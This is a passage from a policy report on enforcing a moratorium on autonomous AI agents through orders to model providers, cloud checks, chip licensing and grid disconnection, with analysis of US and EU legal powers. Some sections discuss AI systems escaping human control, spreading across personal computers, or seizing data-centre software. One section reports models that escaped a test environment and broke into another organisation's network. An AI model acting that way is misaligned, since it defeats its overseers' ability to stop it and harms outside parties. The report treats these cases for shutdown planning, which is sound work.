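The two-server example understates the case for grid control, because a few copies of a model cannot replace a commercial service. If each copy can handle 100 agents at a time by batching their requests, a service with a million agents running at once needs 10,000 copies, 20,000 servers and 200 megawatts before cooling. Someone with 200 kilowatts could run only ten copies, enough for 1,000 agents.

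To hide the large service at sites of less than 500 kilowatts each, its owner would need at least 400 sites. Each would need a lease, a fast internet connection and technicians who knew what they were maintaining. The company would also have to keep selling to the public, and officials could buy the service and ask where it ran. An operation of that size would be hard to keep secret from its own staff, let alone from a government that offered rewards for information.

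A power cut would therefore do the most damage to mass-market services. It would do the least to companies running a few hundred agents for their own research, criminals running open models on rented or stolen computers, and hobbyists using agents at home. Whether this is acceptable depends on the reason for the moratorium. If governments fear that millions of agents will disrupt labour markets or overload public services, stopping the large providers achieves nearly everything they want. But it would leave the main risk in place if they fear a cyberattack by one capable agent, because the remaining users could still run one.

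The first group should worry governments most. A research team at an AI company would have the best models, expert staff and money for private power generation, and it would need no outside customers. A small site under such a team's control could be running some of the most capable agents in the world, so a site's power use is a poor guide to the danger it poses.

### Cutting power to a whole area

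When agents run on scattered computers that officials can't locate, the only remaining way to use the grid is to cut power to everyone nearby. Barnett and colleagues consider this in an appendix on emergencies, such as an AI system that has escaped human control. They regard shutting down a system as relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres, but say it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible if the system has spread widely over personal computers. They list cutting off parts of the electrical grid as an approach for further research, along with large-scale cyberattacks and electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

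Cutting off 10,000 American homes to stop one pair of AI servers would do damage far out of proportion to the target. At the average used earlier, those homes draw about 12.5 megawatts. Cutting them off would interrupt about 625 units of other electricity use for every unit of covered work, compared with 32 at the shared data centre with a covered share of 3 per cent.

Blacking out a whole area might not even work. Laptops have batteries, and a small generator can supply 20 kilowatts. Copies of the AI in the next city would keep running, and those in the blacked-out area could restart when the power returned. To suppress them for the length of a moratorium, the government would have to keep the whole area without power for months. *The Closing Window* raises similar doubts about more extreme measures, noting that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

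No government would consider such a step to enforce a moratorium on invoice agents and automated refunds. Even for an emergency, Barnett and colleagues suggest using the services that an escaped system would need to slow its spread. Cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer online work could check that a new customer is a real person. The same checks would help against dispersed agents under a moratorium, because an agent on a home computer still needs a bank account to make a payment and an email account to chase an invoice.

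## Control at the AI provider, the cloud and the chip

According to Premise 7, control of the grid gives governments something other controls lack. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 is a difficult case for that claim, because it took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide in one evening without involving an electric utility.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 11 June, Amazon told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic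 to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but it left them running.

A written order arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. Anthropic had resisted an informal request for most of the day, but it obeyed the legal order while publicly disagreeing with it.

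Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order under export controls. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global reported.

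The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials wrote the order around foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

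A moratorium on autonomous deployments could have the same result. If it banned agents that act without human approval, and a provider could not tell which of its agents did so, the provider would have to switch them all off or risk penalties.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept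 the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

No utility could have restored service to 100 named organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The order also did little damage to unrelated computing, since Anthropic's other models and everything else in the same data centres kept running.

But the order may not have removed the ability that worried officials. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought that the government had overreacted. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked the department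 whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability. A moratorium that named particular models could also leave the abilities it targeted available in others.

### Orders to model providers

An AI provider sees much more of a customer's AI use than an electric utility does. When the bookkeeping firm in Lyon sends a request to the AI company in California, the company receives the account name, the text and usually a list of the tools that the model may call. The company can refuse requests that include a tool list, limit how many requests an account sends per hour, or close the account.

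Providers already sort requests automatically. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each interaction for dangerous cybersecurity work. If a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. To end the June dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. It succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often.

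A classifier for unattended agents would probably make more mistakes, because a supervised agent can send the same text. Suppose that 10 per cent of a provider's requests come from covered agents, and that the classifier blocks 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 requests, it would block 90 covered ones and 45 lawful ones, or half a lawful request for each covered one. Disconnecting a data centre with the same covered share would stop nine units of lawful work for each covered unit, so even this mediocre classifier would be 18 times as selective.

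The order would also have to cover indirect customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the models inside internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so a moratorium should name resellers as well as developers.

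To check compliance, officials could open accounts and try to run agents on them. They could also inspect the provider's logs. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, which would let an auditor see what an account had been doing.

Closing the service is enough to stop customers from using a closed model because they never receive its weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. An open model on private hardware is more like the encryption software that the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), noted that such efforts had generally failed.

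Orders to providers could even increase the use of open models. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) argued that the administration's unpredictable approach was giving companies more reason to adopt open-weight models from China.

An order can also cover a provider's own agents, as the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. But officials would need inspectors or whistleblowers inside the company to detect violations.

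### Customer checks and limits at cloud companies

Many AI companies rent their chips. Before renting out a large number, a cloud company could verify who the customer is, who owns the business and what it intends to run. It could then cap the number of chips, watch how the customer uses them, and suspend the account if a government ordered it to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such "know your customer" checks in its plan for pausing AI development, so that only verified and approved users can rent large amounts of computing.

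The cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, how long it uses them, and roughly how much data goes in and out. It usually can't tell whether the customer is running a chatbot or an agent, because reading the customer's data would break its confidentiality promises, and encryption may make the data unreadable. It therefore knows less about the work than the model provider does, but more about who is doing it than the utility does.

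Once officials have identified a customer, the cloud company can shut down that customer's machines within minutes and leave a hospital's servers in the same hall running. If a model provider refused an order, governments could also tell its cloud companies to stop hosting the model. If those companies could not separate the covered model from the provider's other work, they would have to suspend everything the provider ran with them.

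Small rentals are the main weakness of these checks. If the checks applied only to customers who rent at least 1,000 chips, a customer renting 999 could run 62 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips per copy. That would be enough for about 6,200 agents if each copy serves 100. A customer who used several cloud companies could run many more unless the companies shared their records. Front companies could hide the real customer, and so could intermediaries that rent chips and let others use them. The checks also don't apply to a company that owns its chips.

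US export controls have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use restricted US technology remotely. The bill had not become law when Rozenshtein wrote about it in mid-June. It would help enforce a moratorium against foreign companies that rent American chips, but a moratorium would also need rules for domestic customers.

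### Tracking and licensing chips

Governments can track chips from the factory by requiring the manufacturer and each later owner to report sales and movements to a register. Inspectors can then check the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre against the register. These records would also help inspectors find the small sites that utilities overlook.

A chip could also help verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to a firm in Ohio had moved to another continent, but not what it was running. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, proposed to require location verification for export-controlled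 AI chips.

Licensing would go further by making chips work only with permission. It is the central idea of the "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025. To stop training runs above a set amount of computing, they proposed combining controls inside the chips with registers of chips and customers, export controls and limits on production. The table lists their main mechanisms for the chips, with their estimates of the research still needed.

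| Mechanism | How it works | Research needed (2025 estimate) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cap | The chip stops after a set number of calculations | Several years | Developers can split a job into smaller ones |
| Offline licensing | The chip stops when its licence runs out | Less than a year, using firmware | Owners may forge licences or alter the firmware |
| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a limited group | Less than a year | Training can be spread across groups |
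| Model locking | Only approved chips can decrypt and run the weights | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse the model |

Offline licensing is the most useful of these for a moratorium on deployment. The authority would license each chip for a limited time or number of calculations, and the owner would have to apply for a new licence before the old one ran out. The licence could arrive on a portable drive, so the site would not need an internet connection. Unlike cutting grid power, licensing would also work at sites with their own gas turbines or outside the G7.

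A limit on calculations would be a poor way to stop agents by a given date. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second would use up an allowance of 10²¹ calculations in about 12 days at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the allowance would last almost four months, and inference often leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. A time limit is more predictable but still slow. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped renewing them.

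Shorter licences would let a pause take effect sooner but increase the danger of accidental shutdowns. If chips needed a new licence every day, a fault at the licensing authority could disable the chips that hospitals and banks rely on. The authority would also attract hackers, since whoever stole its keys could issue licences to anyone.

Even a perfect licence would switch off the whole chip, so it couldn't stop the invoice agent without also stopping the student's chatbot, unless the chip could tell them apart. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss more ambitious hardware, a tamper-proof box containing the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. The second processor might identify which model was running, but it would provide no better evidence than the model provider has about whether a person in Lyon had approved a payment.

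Governments could also stop the production of new chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on production that rival states could verify easily, because only a few dozen advanced factories matter. Epoch AI reports that the world's compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, a halt a year ago would have left the world with 38 per cent of the compute it has now. Halting production is a powerful way to limit the number of future agents, but it doesn't stop any that are already running.

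### What governments could use now

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded how technologically ready such measures were. A high grade means there are no technological hurdles, a medium grade means real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade means even working prototypes are lacking or important aspects remain undefined.

Most measures that depend on people and records received high grades, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres, and restricting what they do at the level of the whole site. Restricting model access to selected users and limiting the release of open weights also received high grades. Moving AI chips into a few declared data centres and protecting model weights from theft received medium grades. Location tracking and usage controls built into the chips received low grades.

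The low grade for chip controls is consistent with the estimate of less than a year for offline licensing, because that estimate is for firmware, which a well-resourced owner could alter. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves rate its resistance to tampering as low. A government that began a moratorium soon would have to rely on inspectors and orders to companies, even if chip controls might work later.

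*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) shows how these measures might work together. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

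The coalition would locate existing chips, concentrate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. At each facility, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. This check suits an agreement that restricts training but lets people keep using current AI. Under a moratorium on agents, inspectors would also need to find out who is using the existing models and with how much supervision.

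In this plan, electricity helps to find the chips. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring alongside supply records, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

### How the four controls compare

The table's ratings assume that governments have the legal powers they need and that officials have identified the covered work as well as each control allows.

| Control | Selectivity | Speed | Coverage | Ease of escape | Harm to others |
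|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the model provider | High: one model, account or feature | Hours | The provider's closed models, wherever they run | Easy for users who can switch to open or foreign models | Low if the provider can identify agents; moderate if it must withdraw a model |
| Cloud checks and limits | Medium: one customer's machines | Minutes once the customer is known | Rented chips | Moderate: small rentals, front companies, owned chips | Low, unless the customer serves many others |
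| Chip tracking and licensing | Low: whole chips | Days or weeks after years of preparation | Chips with the necessary features, in any country | Hard if the hardware resists tampering; easier with firmware | High where chips do mixed work |
| Grid disconnection | Low: a hall or building | Seconds for the grid supply; days or longer if the site has backup | Large sites in participating countries | Easy for small sites and those with their own power | High at shared sites |

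Orders to providers should come first because they are the most selective control and take effect within hours. They work least well against open models on private hardware. Only chip records and inspections help much there, and mainly with chips sold after the records begin. The grid is not the best option in any column. Power can be disconnected faster than the other controls can be applied, but the computers keep running if the site has batteries and generators.

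### Whether the grid adds a useful extra layer

The argument for defence in depth is that a control worse than the others can still be worth having if it works when they fail. A provider may refuse an order or lose control of its software, but a utility could still open a breaker.

Orders to providers and disconnection from the grid are both weak against dispersed open models, so disconnection adds less protection than it would if the two failed for unrelated reasons. As an invented example, suppose that orders to providers fail to stop 20 of every 100 covered agents. Of those 20, 14 use open models at small sites that officials can't find, and 6 belong to large companies that won't or can't comply. Disconnection could help only with the 6, and if it stopped half of them, 17 would remain. If it could stop half of all 20, only 10 would remain.

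If a provider refuses an order, officials usually have options other than the grid. If the company in California ignored an order about the invoice agent, they could go to the cloud company that owns the chips and then to the owner of the Ontario building. Either could stop the computers more precisely than the utility could, and the building's owner could also keep the generators off. In these cases an order to the site operator would work at least as well as a power cut, so a government would need the utility only if the provider, the cloud company and the building's owner all refused.

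When one company develops the model, owns the chips and runs the building, the utility may be the only outside business that can interrupt the work, which gives grid control an advantage. But such a company may have its own power plant, as xAI does near Memphis. Disconnection would work best against a company that controls its own computing but still buys its electricity, and governments would have to act before it installed turbines.

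The August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff describes a failure of software controls in July, when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without instructions to do so. This failure to contain the models does not necessarily mean that the company had lost the ability to switch them off. As long as its staff can stop the servers, they can do so faster and with less damage than a utility could by cutting their power.

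The grid would matter more if an AI system had taken over the software that manages the data centre, so that staff could no longer trust their remote controls. Even then, someone inside the building could open the electrical switches by hand. The utility's breaker would be most useful if staff could not get in, or if the owner refused to admit inspectors. Backup power would still keep the site running, so governments planning for this emergency should require a manual switch that also disconnects the batteries and generators, and test it in advance.

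Grid rules are most clearly useful before anyone cuts the power, when a large site applies for a connection. It has to apply whether its chips came from an authorised seller or a smuggler. Regulators could require the applicant to name its main computing customers, say whether the site will run covered agents, and describe its backup power. PJM's proposed registry would already have collected the backup power details.

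Officials could then compare the answers with the site's electricity meter readings. If a site declared 2,000 servers at 10 kilowatts each, it should draw about 24 megawatts, including cooling and electrical losses. If it drew 50 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask what was using the other 26. The readings could reveal undeclared machines, but not what they were running. A chip register would miss machines that had entered the country illegally, and a model provider would not know about machines running another provider's model.

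An AI law could require the same declarations, with fines for companies that lied, without involving the grid. A connection rule adds a practical incentive, because a site cannot receive power until it has made its declaration. The rule works best on new sites. At existing ones, regulators would have to wait until the owners asked for more power or place the owners under a separate legal duty to register.

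## Legal authority in the G7 countries

Premise 5 requires that an official can order a utility to cut off a data centre because of the software it runs, and that the order would survive in court. No G7 government clearly has this power. Their electricity laws let officials ration supply when power is short or the network is in danger. Their laws on AI, data and exports let officials act against a product or a company, but not through the company's electricity supplier. A moratorium enforced through the grid would therefore need new legislation in all seven countries. Italy could adopt it very quickly, while Canada would need its provinces to take part.

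### US emergency powers over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the closest thing the US federal government has to a power to shut off electricity. The Department of Energy (DOE) used it for its May 2026 order on backup generators. The section lets the government act without notice or a hearing during a war, or in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, "or other causes". The government can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, and set compensation if the parties disagree about terms. Orders that may conflict with environmental law expire within 90 days unless DOE renews them.

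Everything on that list supplies electricity to someone. DOE could argue that delivering power to homes sometimes means withholding it from a data centre, but that argument works only when there isn't enough for both. DOE's regulations apply the section to entities that own or operate generation, transmission or distribution facilities. A data centre would qualify because of its generators, which DOE wants running in an emergency.

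The words "or other causes" once looked like a way around these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* described DOE as having "broad discretion to require almost any change to the operation" of the electricity system for a time. On that reading, a dangerous AI system might have qualified as one of the "other causes."

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a much narrower view of DOE's emergency power in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on 11 September 2026. Shortly before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, DOE had ordered it to stay open, although state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its replacement. The court held that DOE may use the power only when a lack of electricity threatens serious harm and DOE itself, not the states, has to act at once. Judge Pillard's opinion for the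 court relied partly on the order of the provisions in the Federal Power Act. Section 202(a) encourages voluntary cooperation among utilities, and 202(b) allows a compulsory connection when a state or utility asks for one. The emergency power comes after both, which suggested to the court that Congress meant it as a last resort.

*Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's warning that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute". In December the court rejected DOE's bid to overturn the decision, according to *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026).

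An AI system that is dangerous for reasons other than its electricity use does not make the supply inadequate, so under this ruling DOE could not use section 202(c) against it. That is not certain, because the case concerned an order to keep a plant running, and a court in another part of the country could read the section differently. The war clause doesn't mention a shortage, but even in a war DOE could order only the measures on the list. DOE itself has not tried to separate this authority from electricity supply. Its August order for the same coal plant, *Order No. 202-26-39*, cited rising demand or a shortage before adding "other causes".

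### Using an electricity shortage to restrict AI

A real electricity shortage would give DOE a better case, because data centres are a leading cause of the growth in demand. If the mid-Atlantic grid were 1,000 megawatts short on a hot evening and DOE had utilities disconnect the sites that run covered agents first, the cut would relieve a real emergency.

The choice of sites is the weak point, because saving a megawatt at a site running AI agents helps the grid no more than saving one at a site that processes payrolls. Under section 202(g), federal regulators must require utilities to deal with shortages "without undue prejudice or disadvantage" to any of their customers. DOE would need a reason for its choice related to electricity, such as a site's location or the quality of its backup supply.

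If internal documents showed that the real reason was AI safety, the owners could argue that the shortage was a pretext. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. French courts similarly annul decisions for *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one the legislature granted it for. British courts have applied the same principle since *Padfield* in 1968.

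Even an order issued during a real shortage would end when the shortage did. Legal powers to manage electricity shortages can therefore reduce AI use for an evening, as a side effect, but they can't lawfully support a suspension lasting months.

DOE would be in a stronger position if an AI system attacked the grid itself. Under section 215A of the same Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency after a cyberattack or physical attack on critical electrical equipment, or when one is imminent. DOE can then order measures to protect or restore the grid for up to 15 days at a time. These powers would cover an AI system that was breaking into substations, but not one doing ordinary office work such as chasing unpaid invoices.

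### Federal and state authority over large customers

In the United States, the authority to disconnect a retail customer lies mainly with the states. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter* extends federal electricity regulation "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales but has no general authority over power stations, local distribution or sales to final users.

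Very large data centres complicate this division because they often connect directly to the transmission network. DOE argued in October 2025 that FERC could regulate those connections. FERC claimed narrower authority in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), one of six such orders issued in June. It asserted exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service on behalf of large customers. It said the states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and where a project is built.

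FERC did not rule out using its wider powers. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026) quotes Commissioner David LaCerte as saying "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced". It also lists customer-funded equipment for remote disconnection among the orders' requirements. Like the equipment Texas requires, this could make a cut faster. But Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders themselves do not change any tariff. Grid operators can adopt new terms or defend the old ones. Any new terms must be just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory, which FERC judges by their effect on transmission and its cost.

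Sofi (2026) observes in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that no institution has authority over both the wholesale and retail sides of uncertain data-centre demand. A moratorium would face the same division of authority. FERC could regulate the transmission service that reaches a site in Ohio, but Ohio's regulator supervises the utility's contract with the owner. FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan in October partly on the grounds that it intruded on the states' authority. Most of Texas's grid lies outside FERC's authority over wholesale sales, so the state could do more by itself.

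State regulators would still have to deal with the utility's duty to serve. In return for a local monopoly, a utility must supply customers who pay and follow the rules, without undue discrimination. The usual grounds for disconnection are unpaid bills, tampering and danger to people or equipment. Regulators do allow different terms for customers who impose different costs. Sofi reports that American Electric Power's Ohio utility had requests for more than 30,000 megawatts before its special data-centre tariff took effect. Requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts once developers had to pay for studies, and developers eventually signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects that singling out data centres is discriminatory.

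The tariff can be justified as protecting other customers, who might otherwise have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that never opens. A moratorium could not be justified this way, because an autonomous agent costs the utility no more to supply than a chatbot does. State legislatures could create a new ground for disconnection, but all 50 would have to agree. Congress could create one for the whole country, because it largely set the boundary between federal and state power over electricity.

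### Other US federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct parts of the economy for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Title I allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to require private businesses to give priority to certain contracts. A president might try to use Title I to allocate electricity or computing away from covered agents. But the Act restricts control of the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to national defence, so the president would have to find that electricity or computing was scarce, rather than that agents were dangerous.

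Sofi reports that in April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Act to speed up the construction of grid and energy infrastructure, rather than to restrict electricity use. The Act also would not allow the government to take over a data centre, because Congress let the Act's requisition power over property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Act is also an unstable basis for a long suspension. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years and attach new conditions to Title I. Congress had already let them lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some provisions are permanent. One of them protects companies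 from liability when they comply with an order under the Act. A moratorium statute would need to protect utilities in the same way, or they would face lawsuits from their largest customers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president might use it to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips for AI agents, but it would not cover an American company serving American customers.

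Export controls have already taken AI models offline. The June 2026 order to Anthropic probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act allows the Commerce Department to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

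The department can issue an "is informed" letter quickly, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. But the power concerns access by foreigners, so a letter would not stop an agent if its provider could reliably limit it to American users and staff. The Act also gives the department no authority over utilities.

| Power | Who may use it | Required purpose | Against whom | How long | Review or compensation |
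|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | DOE | Relieving an inadequate electricity supply | Owners and operators of electrical facilities | Temporary; 90 days, renewable, if it may conflict with environmental law | Court review; DOE may set payments between parties |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | DOE, after the president declares an emergency | Protecting the grid from attack | Owners, users and operators of critical grid equipment | 15 days, renewable | Court review; recovery of costs |
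| Defense Production Act, Title I | President | National defence | Businesses | While Congress keeps the power alive | Court review; protection for companies that comply |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Meeting a foreign threat | Property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable | Limited court review |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | National security and arms control | Companies giving foreigners access to technology | Until the department withdraws it | Mainly constitutional claims; no compensation |

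### US constitutional limits

If all these powers are too narrow, the seriousness of the danger does not by itself give a president authority to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court has also expected agencies to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance, such as whether to halt a large part of the AI industry.

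Under a clear statute, the government might owe site owners less compensation than they expect. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners no compensation because it had not taken possession of the mines. A peacetime moratorium would be harder to defend. Courts would consider how much value the owner had lost and what they could reasonably have expected when building the site. A short suspension with a fixed end date is safer on both counts.

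Owners could also demand a hearing. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a publicly owned utility must give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before it cuts them off. When the danger is urgent, courts sometimes accept a hearing held soon after the government acts. The three-day deadline in a staged cut would allow time for a brief hearing first.

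Free speech law is a less predictable obstacle. Some US federal courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and customers use chatbots to write and publish. A rule against unattended payments would regulate conduct, but cutting power to a shared site would also stop a great deal of lawful writing. The government would therefore have to explain why it had not chosen a narrower measure.

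Congress can impose duties directly on utilities, but under *Printz v. United States* (1997) it can't make state officials carry out a federal programme. Some states may refuse to help. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing to those that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A valid federal statute would override the Act. Without one, Montana's officials would have to meet that test or ask the legislature to change the law.

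### European Union law

The EU's 2019 Electricity Directive requires network operators to give customers access without discrimination. Under Article 6, an operator may refuse access if it lacks capacity, but it must justify the refusal on objective technical and economic grounds. It can therefore refuse a customer because its cables are full, but not because of the software the customer runs. Amendments in 2024 added flexible connection agreements, which let a customer connect to a congested network on condition that the operator can limit its supply when capacity is short.

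The EU's 2019 regulation on preparing for electricity crises sets a similar limit. It defines a crisis as a significant shortage of electricity or an inability to supply it to customers. In a crisis, governments may use non-market measures, such as compulsory disconnection, only as a last resort, and the measures must be necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary.

EU law gives officials much more power over AI itself. Since 2 August 2026, national market surveillance authorities have been able to use Article 79 of the AI Act against a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. After evaluating the system, an authority can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission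 then have three months to object.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but the proposal did not cover its powers to request these measures or impose these fines.

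A French authority could therefore act against the Lyon bookkeeping firm's invoice agent even though the chips are in Ontario, because the Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI. But the authority would have to show that this particular agent was risky, whereas a moratorium would suspend a whole class of agents without evaluating each one. The natural way to do that is to add the class to the prohibited practices in Article 5, which have applied since 2 February 2025. This would require new EU legislation.

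France, Germany and Italy would have trouble acting without the EU. The AI Act sets common rules for the single market and generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the development, sale or use of AI systems. A government could try to rely on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each country, but the Court of Justice does not accept such claims automatically. It would probably require the government to explain how restricting commercial uses such as automated refunds protects national security.

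### Proportionality and property in Europe

European courts ask whether a restriction can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would do so equally well, and whether the harm is excessive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and restrictions on either must pass this test. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects property and applies in the United Kingdom as well as the three EU members of the G7.

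The second part of the test would be the hardest for grid enforcement to meet. Disconnecting a shared site stops far more permitted work than an order to the AI provider does, so a European court would expect the government to have first tried orders to the provider, the cloud company and the site's owner, or to explain why it couldn't. The staged cut meets this requirement if officials keep a record of each refusal.

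Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium shows the legal risk of improvising such a measure. In March of that year, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the government had the country's oldest reactors shut down for three months while it reviewed their safety. The authorities relied on a provision of the existing Atomic Energy Act on dangerous plants. Administrative courts later ruled that the order to shut down the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not given the plant's owner, RWE, a proper hearing.

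Parliament then passed a law to phase out nuclear power permanently. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it but found that some owners deserved compensation for wasted investments and lost rights to produce electricity. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The law held up in court far better than the improvised order had. For AI, legislators could settle the questions of a hearing and compensation in advance.

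### Germany, France and Italy

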